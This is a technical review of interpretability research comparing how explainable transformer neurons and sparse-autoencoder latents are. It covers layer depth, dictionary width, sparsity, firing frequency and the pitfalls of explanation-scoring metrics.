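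A neuron can also have one job in this sense and still score poorly on an explanation test. A scorer given the description "detects 'iy'" wouldn't predict any activity on "do it yourself". Cammarata would count the phrase as an offshoot of the same job, but the missed activation would lower the explanation's score. His 90% figure could therefore be correct even if far fewer neurons have a short description that accurately predicts their activations.

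### What a neuron adds to the output

The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on whether one looks at its input or its output. A neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore examined which concepts these vectors contribute.

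One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct adds "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its effect is the same in both cases, although a list of the texts that activate it would seem to mix computer security with the Bible. Transluce's description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John.

In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. This suggests that one form of polysemanticity is rare in practice. In Bricken and colleagues' example of it, a neuron serves two contexts, and its output must promote two unrelated tokens at the same time.

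The result is weaker evidence about the form of polysemanticity that lowers explanation scores. A neuron that fires with the same sign on ten unrelated kinds of text adds the same vector in all ten, so it could have a single output concept and still be very hard to describe by what activates it.

Shone and Dunlap also found that changing a fact in a model usually requires changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. This fits Huang and colleagues' finding that information is widely distributed in GPT-2 XL, but it doesn't imply that individual neurons are unreadable. When Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers.

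Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as using trained methods. Both uses required only a search through the neurons' top-activating passages, descriptions and output concepts, with no extra training or labels.

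### Larger models need more neurons per token

Goodfire measured sparsity in one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to that work, extended the measurements to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. For each model, the study measured how many neurons have to stay active on a token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. In every family of dense models (those without experts), larger models needed more neurons but a smaller share of their total.

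| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M, 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B, 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1B, 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B, 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In Gemma 3, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, but the largest model still needs an average of about 4,600 neurons in each of its 62 layers. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, Goodfire kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, and left the shared expert untouched. Counting the shared expert raises the proportion kept to 18%. If all the active neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss limit.

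More active neurons make a complete account of what the model does on one token much longer, though they don't make each neuron harder to interpret. Shortening that account is one of the main reasons for using a dictionary, which typically has tens of active latents per layer.

The counts are high partly because this test sets the remaining neurons to zero without any correction. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest neurons in Gemma 3 4B but trained a linear map to adjust what those neurons added to the residual stream. The predictions then stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders, although transcoders reconstructed the MLP output more accurately.

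Routing tokens to experts could also make neurons look more selective. An expert's neurons process only the tokens the router sends them, and the router may already have grouped similar tokens together. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and neurons looked almost as selective. Much of the selectivity in those models therefore seems to come from the grouping. This may not be true of Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself. Routing also can't explain Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, which is a dense model.

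### Whether unusual text would change the result

In another reply to Goodfire, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that the choice of text is crucial. Interpretability is most useful when a model does something unexpected, so descriptions that work on familiar text may fail where people need them most. The post proposes testing descriptions on gibberish, tokens that trigger strange behaviour, patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt, system prompts, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards).

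This objection also applies to latents, which researchers have mostly scored on ordinary web text. It would favour dictionaries only if latents kept their meanings on unusual text better than neurons do. A dictionary could do worse than neurons on such text, because it learns from a sample of activations and may reconstruct unfamiliar ones poorly, whereas the neurons always include everything the MLP block computes.

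testingthewaters also suggests a simple standard, which is that an explanation should be more informative about a model's behaviour than reading the prompt. Shone and Dunlap's harmful-text experiment comes closest to testing this, because it compared neurons with keyword and similarity searches of the text itself. But detecting harmful text is easier than predicting what a model will do with it.

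### Neurons and latents under the same tests

There are no equivalent figures for latents to compare with Goodfire's headline figures or Shone and Dunlap's 1%. Latents might also score higher if agents spent as much effort describing them as they spent on neurons, or if researchers counted only the concepts that latents add to the output. Arora and colleagues tested neurons and latents in the same way, but they compared circuit size rather than explanation quality. Their result removes one reason to prefer latents for circuit tracing but does not affect EleutherAI's scores.

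Shabalin and Piotrowski provide the most direct comparison of what neurons and latents represent. They tested how easily a model could tell units apart, and also looked for the unit that best detected each of 1,500 two-word phrases. The chosen neurons had an average score of 0.988, where chance is 0.5. In the text that most strongly activated each chosen unit, transcoder latents fired on the phrase itself for 75.6% of the phrases. Neurons did so for almost none, except in Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, where the figure was 20.1%. A neuron can therefore be useful for detecting a phrase without representing it specifically, and dictionaries still have a clear advantage for concepts this narrow.

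In late layers, many latents are close copies of neurons. Across 13 public transcoders, about half of all latent activations in these layers came from latents whose input and output weights both matched those of a single neuron. These latents were more likely to reappear when Shabalin and Piotrowski retrained a transcoder from a different random starting point. In one dictionary of 32,000 latents, 9,800 had a close match in another training run, and 7,600 of those also matched a neuron. Such a latent typically fires about a third as often as its neuron, so some of the latents' higher scores in late layers may come from dropping part of a neuron's activity rather than from representing a new concept.

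## How scores change from early to late layers

We can't tell from the published results whether neurons and latents score more alike with depth, as one might expect if many late latents are close copies of neurons. The largest studies each scored either neurons or latents layer by layer, but not both, and they used different models and tests. The hardest layers to explain were the late ones in GPT-2 XL, those about a third of the way through in Llama 3.1 8B, and the earliest ones in Gemma 2 9B.

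### Neurons in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.1 8B

In GPT-2 XL, neurons' scores fall with depth, according to Atkinson and Feucht's summary of the OpenAI study. But the average top-and-random score in layer 10 of 48 is 0.147, almost the same as the 0.151 that Choi and colleagues give for the whole model. If top-and-random scores fell steadily from the first layer to the last, layer 10 should be clearly above average. So either a few very early layers raise the average, or the decline is mostly in the scores on random text.

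In Llama 3.1 8B, the average neuron score falls from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rises through the rest of the model's 32 layers. This doesn't fit OpenAI's suggestion that later layers are harder to explain. Each layer's average covers 28,672 poles, so the dip isn't due to chance.

Choi and colleagues found a similar curve with two other explainers on a sample of 2,000 neurons. This agreement is limited evidence for the curve, because all three explainers were either GPT-4o-mini or models trained on descriptions from it. If GPT-4o-mini is bad at describing what neurons around layer 11 do, the other two probably are too.

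In GPT-2 XL, the most common score in a layer is usually close to 0, while in Llama it is close to 0.5 or higher. The score distributions in layers 14–18 and 30–31 of Llama have two peaks, which suggests one group of neurons that is easy to describe and another that is hard. Part of the rise in average score after layer 11 could therefore come from a growing share of easy neurons, with the rest staying as hard to describe as before.

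### Latents in Gemma 2 9B

Paulo and colleagues scored about 300 latents per layer from the 131,000-latent Gemma dictionaries. Fuzzing and detection scores were lowest in the earliest layers and stayed roughly constant after the first few. With samples of that size, each layer's median is accurate to about 0.02, so the study could have missed small changes after the first few layers, but it would have detected a decline like the one in GPT-2 XL.

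The low scores in the first layers are surprising. Early layers have combined little information from different words, so their latents should often respond to single tokens, and such latents are the easiest to explain. Consistent with this, Heap and colleagues found that latents in trained Pythia models respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers.

The explainer's instructions may partly explain this. The prompt includes the line "Don't focus on giving examples of important tokens" and an instruction to summarize the pattern instead. For a latent that fires on one word, the best explanation is the word itself, and a summary can only be vaguer. Paulo and colleagues show the explanations of eight latents active in a randomly chosen sentence. Three come from layer 0. One of them, explained as "Various nouns denoting sports, social groups, and objects", has a fuzzing score of 0.57, and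 another, with a similarly broad description of nouns, scores 0.56. The third, for adjectives about a person's expertise, scores 0.83. The two latents from layer 5 score 0.82 and 0.88. Eight latents are too few to show anything about the averages, but the two low scores look more like the result of poor explanations than of latents with no clear meaning.

An explainer that revises its explanations seems to do much better at layer 0. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes an agent that does this for latents. After revision, layer 0 had the highest scores, 0.960 on each of two tests of how well an explanation matches what activates a latent.

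Three other papers scored latents at several depths and found that the layers easiest to interpret were at different depths from those reported above. In *SAEExplainer*, He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain a latent from its direction, without showing the model any text that activates the latent. *CE-Bench* (2025) measures how latents respond to pairs of contrasting stories, so its scores don't depend on how well an explainer writes. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies dictionaries to DINO, an image model, and scores their latents on photographs of birds.

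| Study | Layers compared | Where latents score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | Early to late, Gemma 2 9B | Everywhere after the first few layers |
| He and colleagues | 4, 12, 20, 29 and 37, Gemma 2 9B | Layer 12, with a dip at layer 20 |
| *From Input to Output* | Including 0, 18 and 24 | Layer 0, for what activates a latent |
| *CE-Bench* | 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 | Layers 10 and 15 |
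| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | Intermediate and final, DINO | Before the final layer |

The first two rows cover the same model, so the model can't explain why they differ. But He and colleagues used a smaller dictionary (16,000 latents) and the more lenient sentence-writing test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues had applied to Llama's neurons.

### The "reputation" latent

All of these tests, except perhaps the one in *CE-Bench*, are based on what activates a latent. Latents in late layers may be better described by their effect on the model's output. For example, strengthening latent 157 in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words associated with reputation, but the explanation based on the text that activates it has a detection score of only 0.6, compared with a median of 0.74 for the dictionary.

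This latent is active where the next word is likely to be about reputation, and the texts leading up to such a word can have little in common. "The scandal badly damaged the firm's" and "Over twenty years she had earned a" could both precede "reputation", although one is about a company in trouble and the other about a successful career. To describe all the texts that activate the latent, an explainer would have to work out what Gemma will predict next, which means approximating everything the model has computed in the previous 32 layers. Describing the latent's effect is easier because it only requires recognizing that several of the promoted words are about reputation. Paulo and colleagues call such units output features and expect them to become harder to explain from their inputs as models become more capable.

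### Intervention scores rise towards the output

For intervention scoring, Paulo and colleagues proceeded as follows with each latent:

1. They took ten prompts that activate the latent and cut each one off at the first active token.
2. They strengthened the latent at that token and recorded which next tokens gained the most probability. Llama 3.1 8B summarised these tokens in a short explanation.
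3. On 30 other prompts, Gemma wrote up to eight tokens with the latent strengthened, and up to eight without.
4. A scorer, also Llama 3.1 8B, read both texts and gave the probability of the explanation after each.

The intervention score is the average difference between the logarithms of these probabilities:

S = E[log p(explanation | altered text)] − E[log p(explanation | normal text)]

If the explanation has a probability of 0.02 after the altered text and 0.005 after the normal text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.4. The team kept the interventions equally strong by adjusting each one until it changed Gemma's next-token probabilities by a set amount.

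Average intervention scores are low in the early layers and higher in the later ones. The team thinks this is probably because later latents are closer to the output. An early latent's effect passes through dozens of layers, which can turn it into different words in different contexts, while a late latent adds almost directly to the model's scores for particular tokens. But the latents of a randomly initialised dictionary had effects that were hard to describe even in late layers, so being close to the output isn't enough to make a latent's effects easy to describe.

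The method may exaggerate the rise. The explainer is given only the next token, so it would miss a latent that changes what the model writes a sentence later. It is also a small model that gets one attempt. In *From Input to Output*, explanations of latents' effects initially scored 0.230 at layer 0 and 0.468 at layer 24, but after revision both layers scored close to 0.69. Early latents may have effects that can be described but take more work to find.

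Detection scores in Gemma don't fall towards the output, which suggests that output features aren't common enough to dominate the late layers. Within layer 32, latents with low fuzzing scores have slightly higher intervention scores on average, as expected if some of them are output features. But the relationship is weak, and it nearly disappears in layer 41, the last layer, where it should be easy to find. Paulo and colleagues don't know why. The "reputation" latent therefore shows how a low score can mislead, but it probably isn't typical of late latents.

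### Two results that seem to conflict

He and colleagues also tested how well their explanations describe a latent's effect, and found the opposite trend in the same model. On Gur-Arieh and colleagues' three-way matching test, success was highest at layer 12 and lowest at layer 37, the latest layer tested. At layer 37, He and colleagues' explanations of what activates latents still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

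Both results can be right, because the explanations were based on different evidence. Paulo et al. wrote theirs from a latent's effects. He et al. started with explanations of activating text, then rewarded their explainer for descriptions that led to strong activations. If what activates a latent and what it promotes become less related in later layers, explanations based on activations should get worse at predicting the latent's effects, even as those effects become easier to describe.

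Gur-Arieh and colleagues give an example of how far apart the two can be. One unit is active mainly on text about business and finance, but it promotes the concept of war. The combination makes sense once one thinks of trade wars and bidding wars, though neither half would suggest the other. They also tried describing a unit from the tokens that its direction v promotes:

w = U · LayerNorm(v)

U is the matrix that turns the model's final residual stream into a score for every token, and w holds those scores. For residual-stream latents in Gemma 2 2B, descriptions based on w matched the latent's effect 56.5% of the time, averaged over all layers, compared with 49.2% for descriptions of activating text and 33% for guessing. The calculation skips every layer between the latent and the output, so it should be most accurate for latents in late layers.

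Some researchers now assume this pattern from the start. The prompt in *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) gives the explainer each latent's depth and promoted tokens. It also suggests that shallow layers tend to respond to specific tokens, middle layers to abstract categories, and deep layers to what comes next. This may well produce better explanations, but those explanations can't serve as evidence that latents follow the pattern.

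### Short excerpts, sparsity and the choice of layers

Excerpt length could affect late layers more than early ones. Paulo and colleagues used 32-token excerpts and expected to miss latents that depend on longer passages. If such latents are more common late in the model, the flat curve in Gemma understates how interpretable the later layers are. Atkinson and Feucht describe an older case where this may have happened. Chandan Singh, Aliyah Hsu and others explained the units of an early dictionary for BERT, a 2018 language model, by finding the short word sequences that activated each unit most. Their scores got worse in later layers, but the method depends heavily on sequence length, so the decline may partly reflect how little text the explainer saw.

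Differences in sparsity are a less likely cause of the Gemma results. The dictionaries have an L0 of 30 to 36 in the first three layers, 32 to 35 in layers 16–23, and 51 to 54 in layers 31–39. The first layers score lower than layers 16–23 although they are about equally sparse, and the much higher L0 in layers 31–39 doesn't visibly change the scores. All the dictionaries have the same width, so the average firing frequency varies only with L0, between about 0.02% and 0.05% of tokens. The remaining possible distortion is that the share of latents that fire too rarely to be scored may differ between layers.

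The choice of layers probably matters more. He et al. tested five sources of explanations on two layers of Gemma 2 27B. In one layer, between 55% and 83% of the explanations passed the test on activating text, depending on the source. In the other, between 27% and 51% did. A study of a single layer could therefore find its latents easy or hard to explain mostly because of which layer it used.

The open dictionary collections would allow a better test, but their own evaluations cover few layers. The Gemma Scope paper compared activation functions on three. He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, trained dictionaries for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B with the same target L0 of 50, so sparsity would not explain differences between layers. But they rated latents only at layers 7, 15 and 23, and report a single overall figure of about 10% uninterpretable. With 128 latents rated per dictionary,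 a true share of 10% could easily be measured as 5% or 15%. They also rated none from the first seven layers or the last eight, where the Gemma latents and the Llama neurons suggest that scores may change.

### Whether neurons and latents follow the same trend

In the published results, scores for neurons and dictionary features don't change with depth in the same way, but the type of unit may not be the reason. Scores fell with depth for both GPT-2 XL's neurons and the BERT dictionary's features. They rose in later layers for Llama's neurons and stayed level for Gemma's dictionary features. In Pythia-70M, dictionary features' lead over other residual-stream directions shrank with depth, but that comparison didn't include neurons.

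Gur-Arieh and colleagues come closest to a fair comparison of neurons and latents. They sampled 40 latents per layer from each dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B and 80 neurons per layer from the model's chat version, and ran the same tests of inputs and effects on both. But the neurons and latents come from different versions of the model, and the results for each group of layers appear only in charts. The comparison in Claude 3 Sonnet used latents from the middle of the model, and nobody has shown that the gap between neurons and latents is the same size in early or late layers.

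## Dictionary width, sparsity and how often a latent fires

Choosing a dictionary means choosing its width and, directly or through a penalty, its L0. Together these determine how often the average latent fires:

average firing frequency = L0 / width

With 40 latents active per token, the average latent fires on 0.24% of tokens in a dictionary of 16,384 latents, and on 0.03% in one of 131,072. Wider and sparser dictionaries have usually had higher explanation scores, but their latents also fire less often on average, and detection tests that use random inactive texts are easier for latents that rarely fire. A higher score therefore doesn't necessarily mean a better dictionary.

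### Wider dictionaries and the latents nobody scored

Paulo and colleagues found that increasing dictionary width in Gemma 2 9B eightfold, from 16,000 to 131,000 latents, raised median scores only slightly, from 0.73 to 0.76 for fuzzing and from 0.70 to 0.74 for detection. Scores vary much more among latents in the same dictionary. With 16,000 latents, the middle half of fuzzing scores ranged from 0.63 to 0.83.

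The two medians also cover different shares of their dictionaries, because the test often left out latents that fired too rarely. About 30% of the wider dictionary's latents fired fewer than 200 times in the 10-million-token sample, compared with about 10% of the narrower one's. These rare latents are probably the most specialised, and a main reason for building a wide dictionary.

The published quartiles give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose the test missed every latent that fired fewer than 200 times. If the missed latents would all have scored below the median, the complete dictionaries would have median fuzzing scores of about 0.68 (wider) and 0.71 (narrower), which reverses their order. If they would all have scored above it, the medians would be about 0.85 and 0.75. The wider dictionary's measured gain of 0.03 is small compared with that range.

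Some evidence goes against the pessimistic case. On the Pile, only 15% of the wider dictionary's latents fired fewer than 200 times, and its median detection score was 0.76 instead of 0.74. But the change of text could have raised the score for other reasons.

In the largest dictionaries, many latents rarely fire. Only 12 million of the 34 million latents in Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet were alive, according to Gao and colleagues, who count a latent as dead if it hasn't fired in 10 million tokens. They reduced the share of dead latents to 7% in their own 16-million-latent dictionary for GPT-4.

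A wide dictionary's latents can also have good explanations and still fail to activate on many texts that fit those explanations. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured this without using explanations. They gave GPT-4.1-mini a set of 15 texts that activate a latent, had it write ten similar ones, and defined the latent's sensitivity as the fraction of the new texts that activated it. In dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with a million. Sensitivity also fell as width increased in smaller dictionaries of all seven designs they tested.

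These misses seem to be real. People compared 62 of the texts that had failed to activate a latent with texts that did activate it, and rated 79% of them indistinguishable, close to the 83% for genuine activating texts. In a dictionary with a million latents, 82 of the 1,347 tested latents with explanation scores of at least 0.9 fired on half or fewer of the similar texts. Such misses are easy to overlook in a detection test because its random inactive texts seldom resemble the active ones.

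Tian and colleagues had an even larger selection problem. They kept only latents that fired on at least 15 texts in 2 million tokens and still fired when the texts were cut to short snippets. This filter removed 51% of the latents at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million, so they compared about half of one dictionary with a fifth of the other.

### Feature splitting and stable features

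A broad latent in a narrow dictionary can become several specialised latents in a wider one, which researchers call feature splitting. In Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, Templeton and colleagues found a general San Francisco latent in a smaller dictionary, and separate latents for places like Alcatraz and the Presidio in their largest. Lieberum and colleagues see splitting as a sign that the extra latents in wide dictionaries don't always cover more concepts. A more specialised latent may be easier to describe, so splitting could raise explanation scores even if the wider dictionary covers no new concepts.

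A related problem, absorption, stops a latent from firing on some inputs that fit its concept. Every pig is a mammal, so a dictionary with one latent for pigs and another for mammals would need both to be active for a text about pigs. It can use just one if the mammal latent fires on every mammal except pigs. This makes the activations sparser, but the mammal latent becomes harder to describe, and its exceptions can look arbitrary. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains that a dictionary that is too narrow may instead merge concepts that often occur together into one latent, which is called hedging.

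If splitting continued indefinitely, no width would give the right set of latents. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that it doesn't. They assume that a model builds its representation f(x) of a text x from a fixed set of M "atomic" features:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each aᵢ is a direction, each zᵢ(x) is the strength of one feature, and at most K features are active in any text. Under some further conditions, they prove that a well-trained dictionary of m latents with an L0 of K recovers feature i whenever

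pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts that contain the feature, T(m) is the combined frequency of all features outside the m most common, and C is a constant. T(m) shrinks as the dictionary gets wider, so more features meet the condition and those already recovered stay recovered. The guarantee is weak, however. For example, if the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i², the number of guaranteed features grows only in proportion to √m, and √m is just 64 for a dictionary of 4,096 latents.

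The experiments found much more stability than that. The team trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. In the dictionaries of 4,096 latents, 73% of directions for one model and 69% for the other had a match in every larger dictionary. When latents were matched by their activations instead, the shares were 60% and 66%. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26–59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for PCA.

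The theory also predicts that a broad latent lost to splitting will return once the dictionary is wide enough. The team found cases, including a latent for words that begin with "a". The table shows how often that latent fired on words with three longer prefixes.

| Latents in the dictionary | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

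At 2,048 latents, separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on most of these words in place of the general one. At 131,072, the dictionary had both the general latent and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when the team gave the smaller dictionaries the same L0 as the largest, so the cause may have been too tight a limit on active latents rather than the width itself. Low L0 also tends to raise explanation scores, so the settings that make latents easiest to describe could be the same ones that break up broad concepts.

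The matching standard was fairly loose. Two directions matched if their cosine similarity was at least 0.7, and an equal mixture of two perpendicular directions has a similarity of 0.71 with each of them. A latent that mixes two concepts could therefore match a latent for just one of them. One of the 4,096-latent dictionaries contained such mixtures, including a latent that responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The widest dictionary had separate latents for these.

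Peng and colleagues' results make it more plausible that a wide dictionary's latents are more than arbitrary subdivisions. But they didn't score explanations, so the results don't show that this is why wide dictionaries score higher. They suggest testing residual streams next, and Lieberum and colleagues have already released dictionaries for that, covering Gemma 2 2B and 9B with six widths from 16,000 to 524,000 latents.

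### Fewer active latents, easier explanations

In an early study of sparsity from 2024, Gao and colleagues used an improved version of Neuron to Graph instead of written explanations. This program describes a latent as a set of short token sequences. For each activating text, it finds the shortest ending that still activates the latent at half strength or more, then replaces any token that doesn't matter to the activation with a wildcard. They measured recall (the share of a latent's activations that these patterns catch) and precision (the share of the patterns' matches where the latent is active).

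In GPT-2 small, dictionaries with more latents and fewer active at once were generally the easiest to describe this way. TopK dictionaries also did better than ReLU ones of the same width and similar L0, with more than 1.5 times the recall and at least 0.9 times the precision. The team attributes this to TopK removing weak, spurious activations. When they replaced latents' activations with values predicted from the patterns, GPT-2's predictions worsened least with large, sparse dictionaries.

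These patterns can capture only simple latents. For one latent, precision was 0.97 and recall 0.56, but for another, both were 0.06 or lower. Preferring low L0 might therefore partly mean preferring latents that depend on a few specific tokens.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *SAEBench* with written explanations and many more dictionaries. They trained over 200, covering seven designs, widths of 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000, and L0 values from 20 to 1,000. They trained each dictionary on the same 500 million tokens, using residual stream activations from a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B or Pythia-160M. For 1,000 latents per dictionary, GPT-4o-mini wrote an explanation of each latent and then used it to classify 14 texts. Ten of the texts were random, two had the strongest activations and two were sampled in proportion to activation strength.

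Scores generally rose with width for all seven designs, and lower L0 often raised them too. Karvonen and colleagues report the scores only in charts, so the size of these effects is hard to compare with the gains in Gemma 2 9B. The score is also plain accuracy on an unbalanced set, so a scorer that always answered "inactive" would get 0.71.

Both trends could partly come from firing frequency. At an L0 of 80, widening a dictionary from 4,096 to 65,536 latents lowers the average firing frequency from 2% to 0.12% of tokens. Lowering L0 at a fixed width also reduces it. To tell whether the latents are better or only rarer, researchers would have to compare latents that fire about equally often in different dictionaries, and choose inactive texts that resemble the active ones.

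### Sparse neurons without a dictionary

Dictionary features differ from ordinary neurons in two ways, since they are sparse and are learned after the model is trained. *Sparse Transformer*, the October 2026 study that also compared transcoders with SAEs, separates these differences by using a model whose own neurons are sparse from the start. Korznikov and colleagues compared explanations of these neurons with explanations of neurons from dense models trained on the same children's stories. They tested each explanation on 20 new texts, half of which activated the neuron.

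| Model | Neurons per layer | Average accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active per token | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Dense, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Dense, same loss as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The first two rows give the cleanest comparison because the models differ only in sparsity. Sparsity raised accuracy by 0.20, from 0.17 to 0.37 above chance. Making a dense model 32 times as wide raised accuracy by only 0.10. If a shortage of neurons were the main reason neurons are hard to explain, the extra width should have helped more.

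The sparse model's neurons score 0.26 higher than those of the dense model with 1,024 neurons, even though the two models predict text about equally well. This is evidence against a different objection, that the sparse model might be easier to explain simply because it is worse at predicting text.

Limiting neuron activity during training seems to matter more than filtering it afterwards. When EleutherAI kept only the most active neurons in Gemma and Llama, scores barely improved. Both models had been trained without the activity limit under which the sparse model's neurons had to be useful.

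Sparsity had a cost, but width could offset it. Across 35 models, the loss closely followed

loss = 1.696 · M^(−0.038) · K^(−0.015)

where M is the number of neurons divided by 256, and K is the number active. Going from 64 active neurons to 8 therefore requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to keep the same loss. Very wide and sparse models wasted some of that width. With 16,384 neurons and eight active, 23% of neurons were dead, compared with 3.5% in the model that the team analysed.

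The team also trained a dense MLP block to imitate the sparse one and found that each dense neuron mixed about 150 of the sparse neurons. This shows what superposition could look like in a layer that handles natural language. But the team had given the dense block a sparse computation to compress, so the result doesn't show that ordinary models learn this kind of mixture by themselves.

Firing frequency confounds these explanation scores, as it does those for dictionaries. An average neuron in the sparse model fires on 0.1% of tokens, probably far less often than one in the dense models, so the texts it fires on are easier to tell from random ones. Even so, sparsity raised neurons' scores here by as much as the lead latents had over neurons in some of the larger models. Scoring a dictionary trained on the dense 8,192-neuron model in the same way would show whether learning new directions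 raises scores beyond what sparsity does.

### Rare latents and false alarms

A balanced test doesn't show how often an explanation is wrong about a rare latent. A scorer that accepts 70% of active texts and wrongly accepts 18% of inactive ones has a detection score of 0.76, slightly above the median for the wider Gemma dictionary. If the latent is active in 0.1% of texts, then out of a million texts the scorer correctly accepts 700 of the 1,000 active ones and wrongly accepts about 180,000 of the 999,000 inactive ones. Only about 0.4% of the texts it accepts are active.

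| Share of texts that activate the latent | Detection score | Share of picked texts that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.76 | 30% |
| 1% | 0.76 | 3.8% |
| 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.4% |

For a latent that fires on 0.1% of texts, half of the scorer's picks would be right only if it wrongly accepted about 0.07% of inactive texts. A test with 100 inactive texts can't measure such a low rate. A scorer that wrongly accepted 0.5% would have about a 61% chance of making no mistakes on those 100 texts, although only 12% of its picks would be right in ordinary text. Comparing rare latents would take thousands of inactive texts per latent, or inactive texts chosen to be difficult.

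Few studies break down explanation scores by firing frequency. Bricken and colleagues found that almost none of the rarest latents in their one-layer model were interpretable, but these latents seemed to be by-products of training. In the million-latent Gemma dictionary, Tian and colleagues found almost no correlation (−0.06) between how often a latent fired and how reliably it fired on similar texts, but their filters had already removed the rarest latents.

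Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, found a clearer difference between rare and common latents. They paraphrased texts and checked whether latents active on the original stayed active. In TopK dictionaries for GPT-2, widening from 3,072 to 12,288 latents while also raising the number active per token lowered the average score from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare latents, but only from 0.998 to 0.956 for common ones. Common latents have an advantage on this test because the team counted a latent as common if it was active on at least half of all inputs, so it would often be active on an unrelated text too. Their "rare" latents fired on 0.5–5% of inputs, still much more often than the average latent in the wider Gemma dictionary.

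To find the cause, the team varied width and the number of active latents (k) separately:

| What varied | Settings | Rare latents that stayed active |
|---|---|---|
| k | 32, 64, 128 | 0.645, 0.591, 0.497 |
| Width | 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575, 0.589, 0.570 |

Dictionary width made almost no difference, but raising k made rare latents less reliable. A TopK dictionary keeps only the k strongest latents, so a small change in wording can remove a latent that was just above the cut-off. With a larger k, the latents around the cut-off are closer in strength. Latents nearest the cut-off dropped out after 94% of paraphrases, and those farthest above it dropped out after 0.6%.

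This conflicts with Tian and colleagues' finding that sensitivity fell with width and rose with L0, even after they controlled for frequency. The two studies used different models, very different widths and different ways of writing new texts, and either set of trends may hold only within the range that study tested. A paraphrase can also change the words a latent responds to, so some of the dropouts may be correct behaviour.

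### What dense latents represent

At the other extreme, some latents fire on more than 10% of tokens. Researchers have often suspected that these dense latents are training artefacts, because the texts that activate them seem to have little in common. They are also hard to test by detection, because there are few inactive texts to compare. If a latent had an independent 10% chance of firing on each token, it would be inactive throughout only about 3% of 32-token texts.

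Simple pattern matching can have the opposite problem. In Gao and colleagues' study, a dictionary with 2,048 latents, 512 of them active at once, got high explanation scores despite this high L0. Its average latent fires on a quarter of all tokens, and many fire much more often, so a pattern that matches almost every token is usually right.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, tested whether training creates dense latents for no good reason. They removed the directions of all dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new dictionary on what was left. It learned very few dense latents. Removing the directions of an equal number of other latents didn't have this effect, so the dense latents reflect something in the model's activations. The team identified several kinds:

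- **Position latents** track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole input.
- **Context-binding latents** follow whichever topic is currently active in a text, so their meaning changes between texts.
- **Nullspace latents** lie in directions that hardly affect which token the model predicts. Some of them help control how confident the prediction is.
- **Alphabet latents** promote or suppress tokens with the same first letter. One fires on 16% of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R.
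- **Meaningful-word latents** depend on a token's part of speech.
- **PCA latents** reconstruct the main direction in which the activations vary.

Several of these would score poorly with a standard explanation even though they have a clear function. Like the "reputation" latent in Gemma 2 9B, an alphabet latent is easy to describe by its effect on the output but not by the text that activates it. For context-binding latents, there may be no fixed description that works. Sun and colleagues strengthened such latents while the model generated text, then had a language model judge whether the new text matched examples of what activated them. The judge found 2–5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text and 53–80% when they came from other texts. They can't rule out that these latents have a constant but very abstract meaning.

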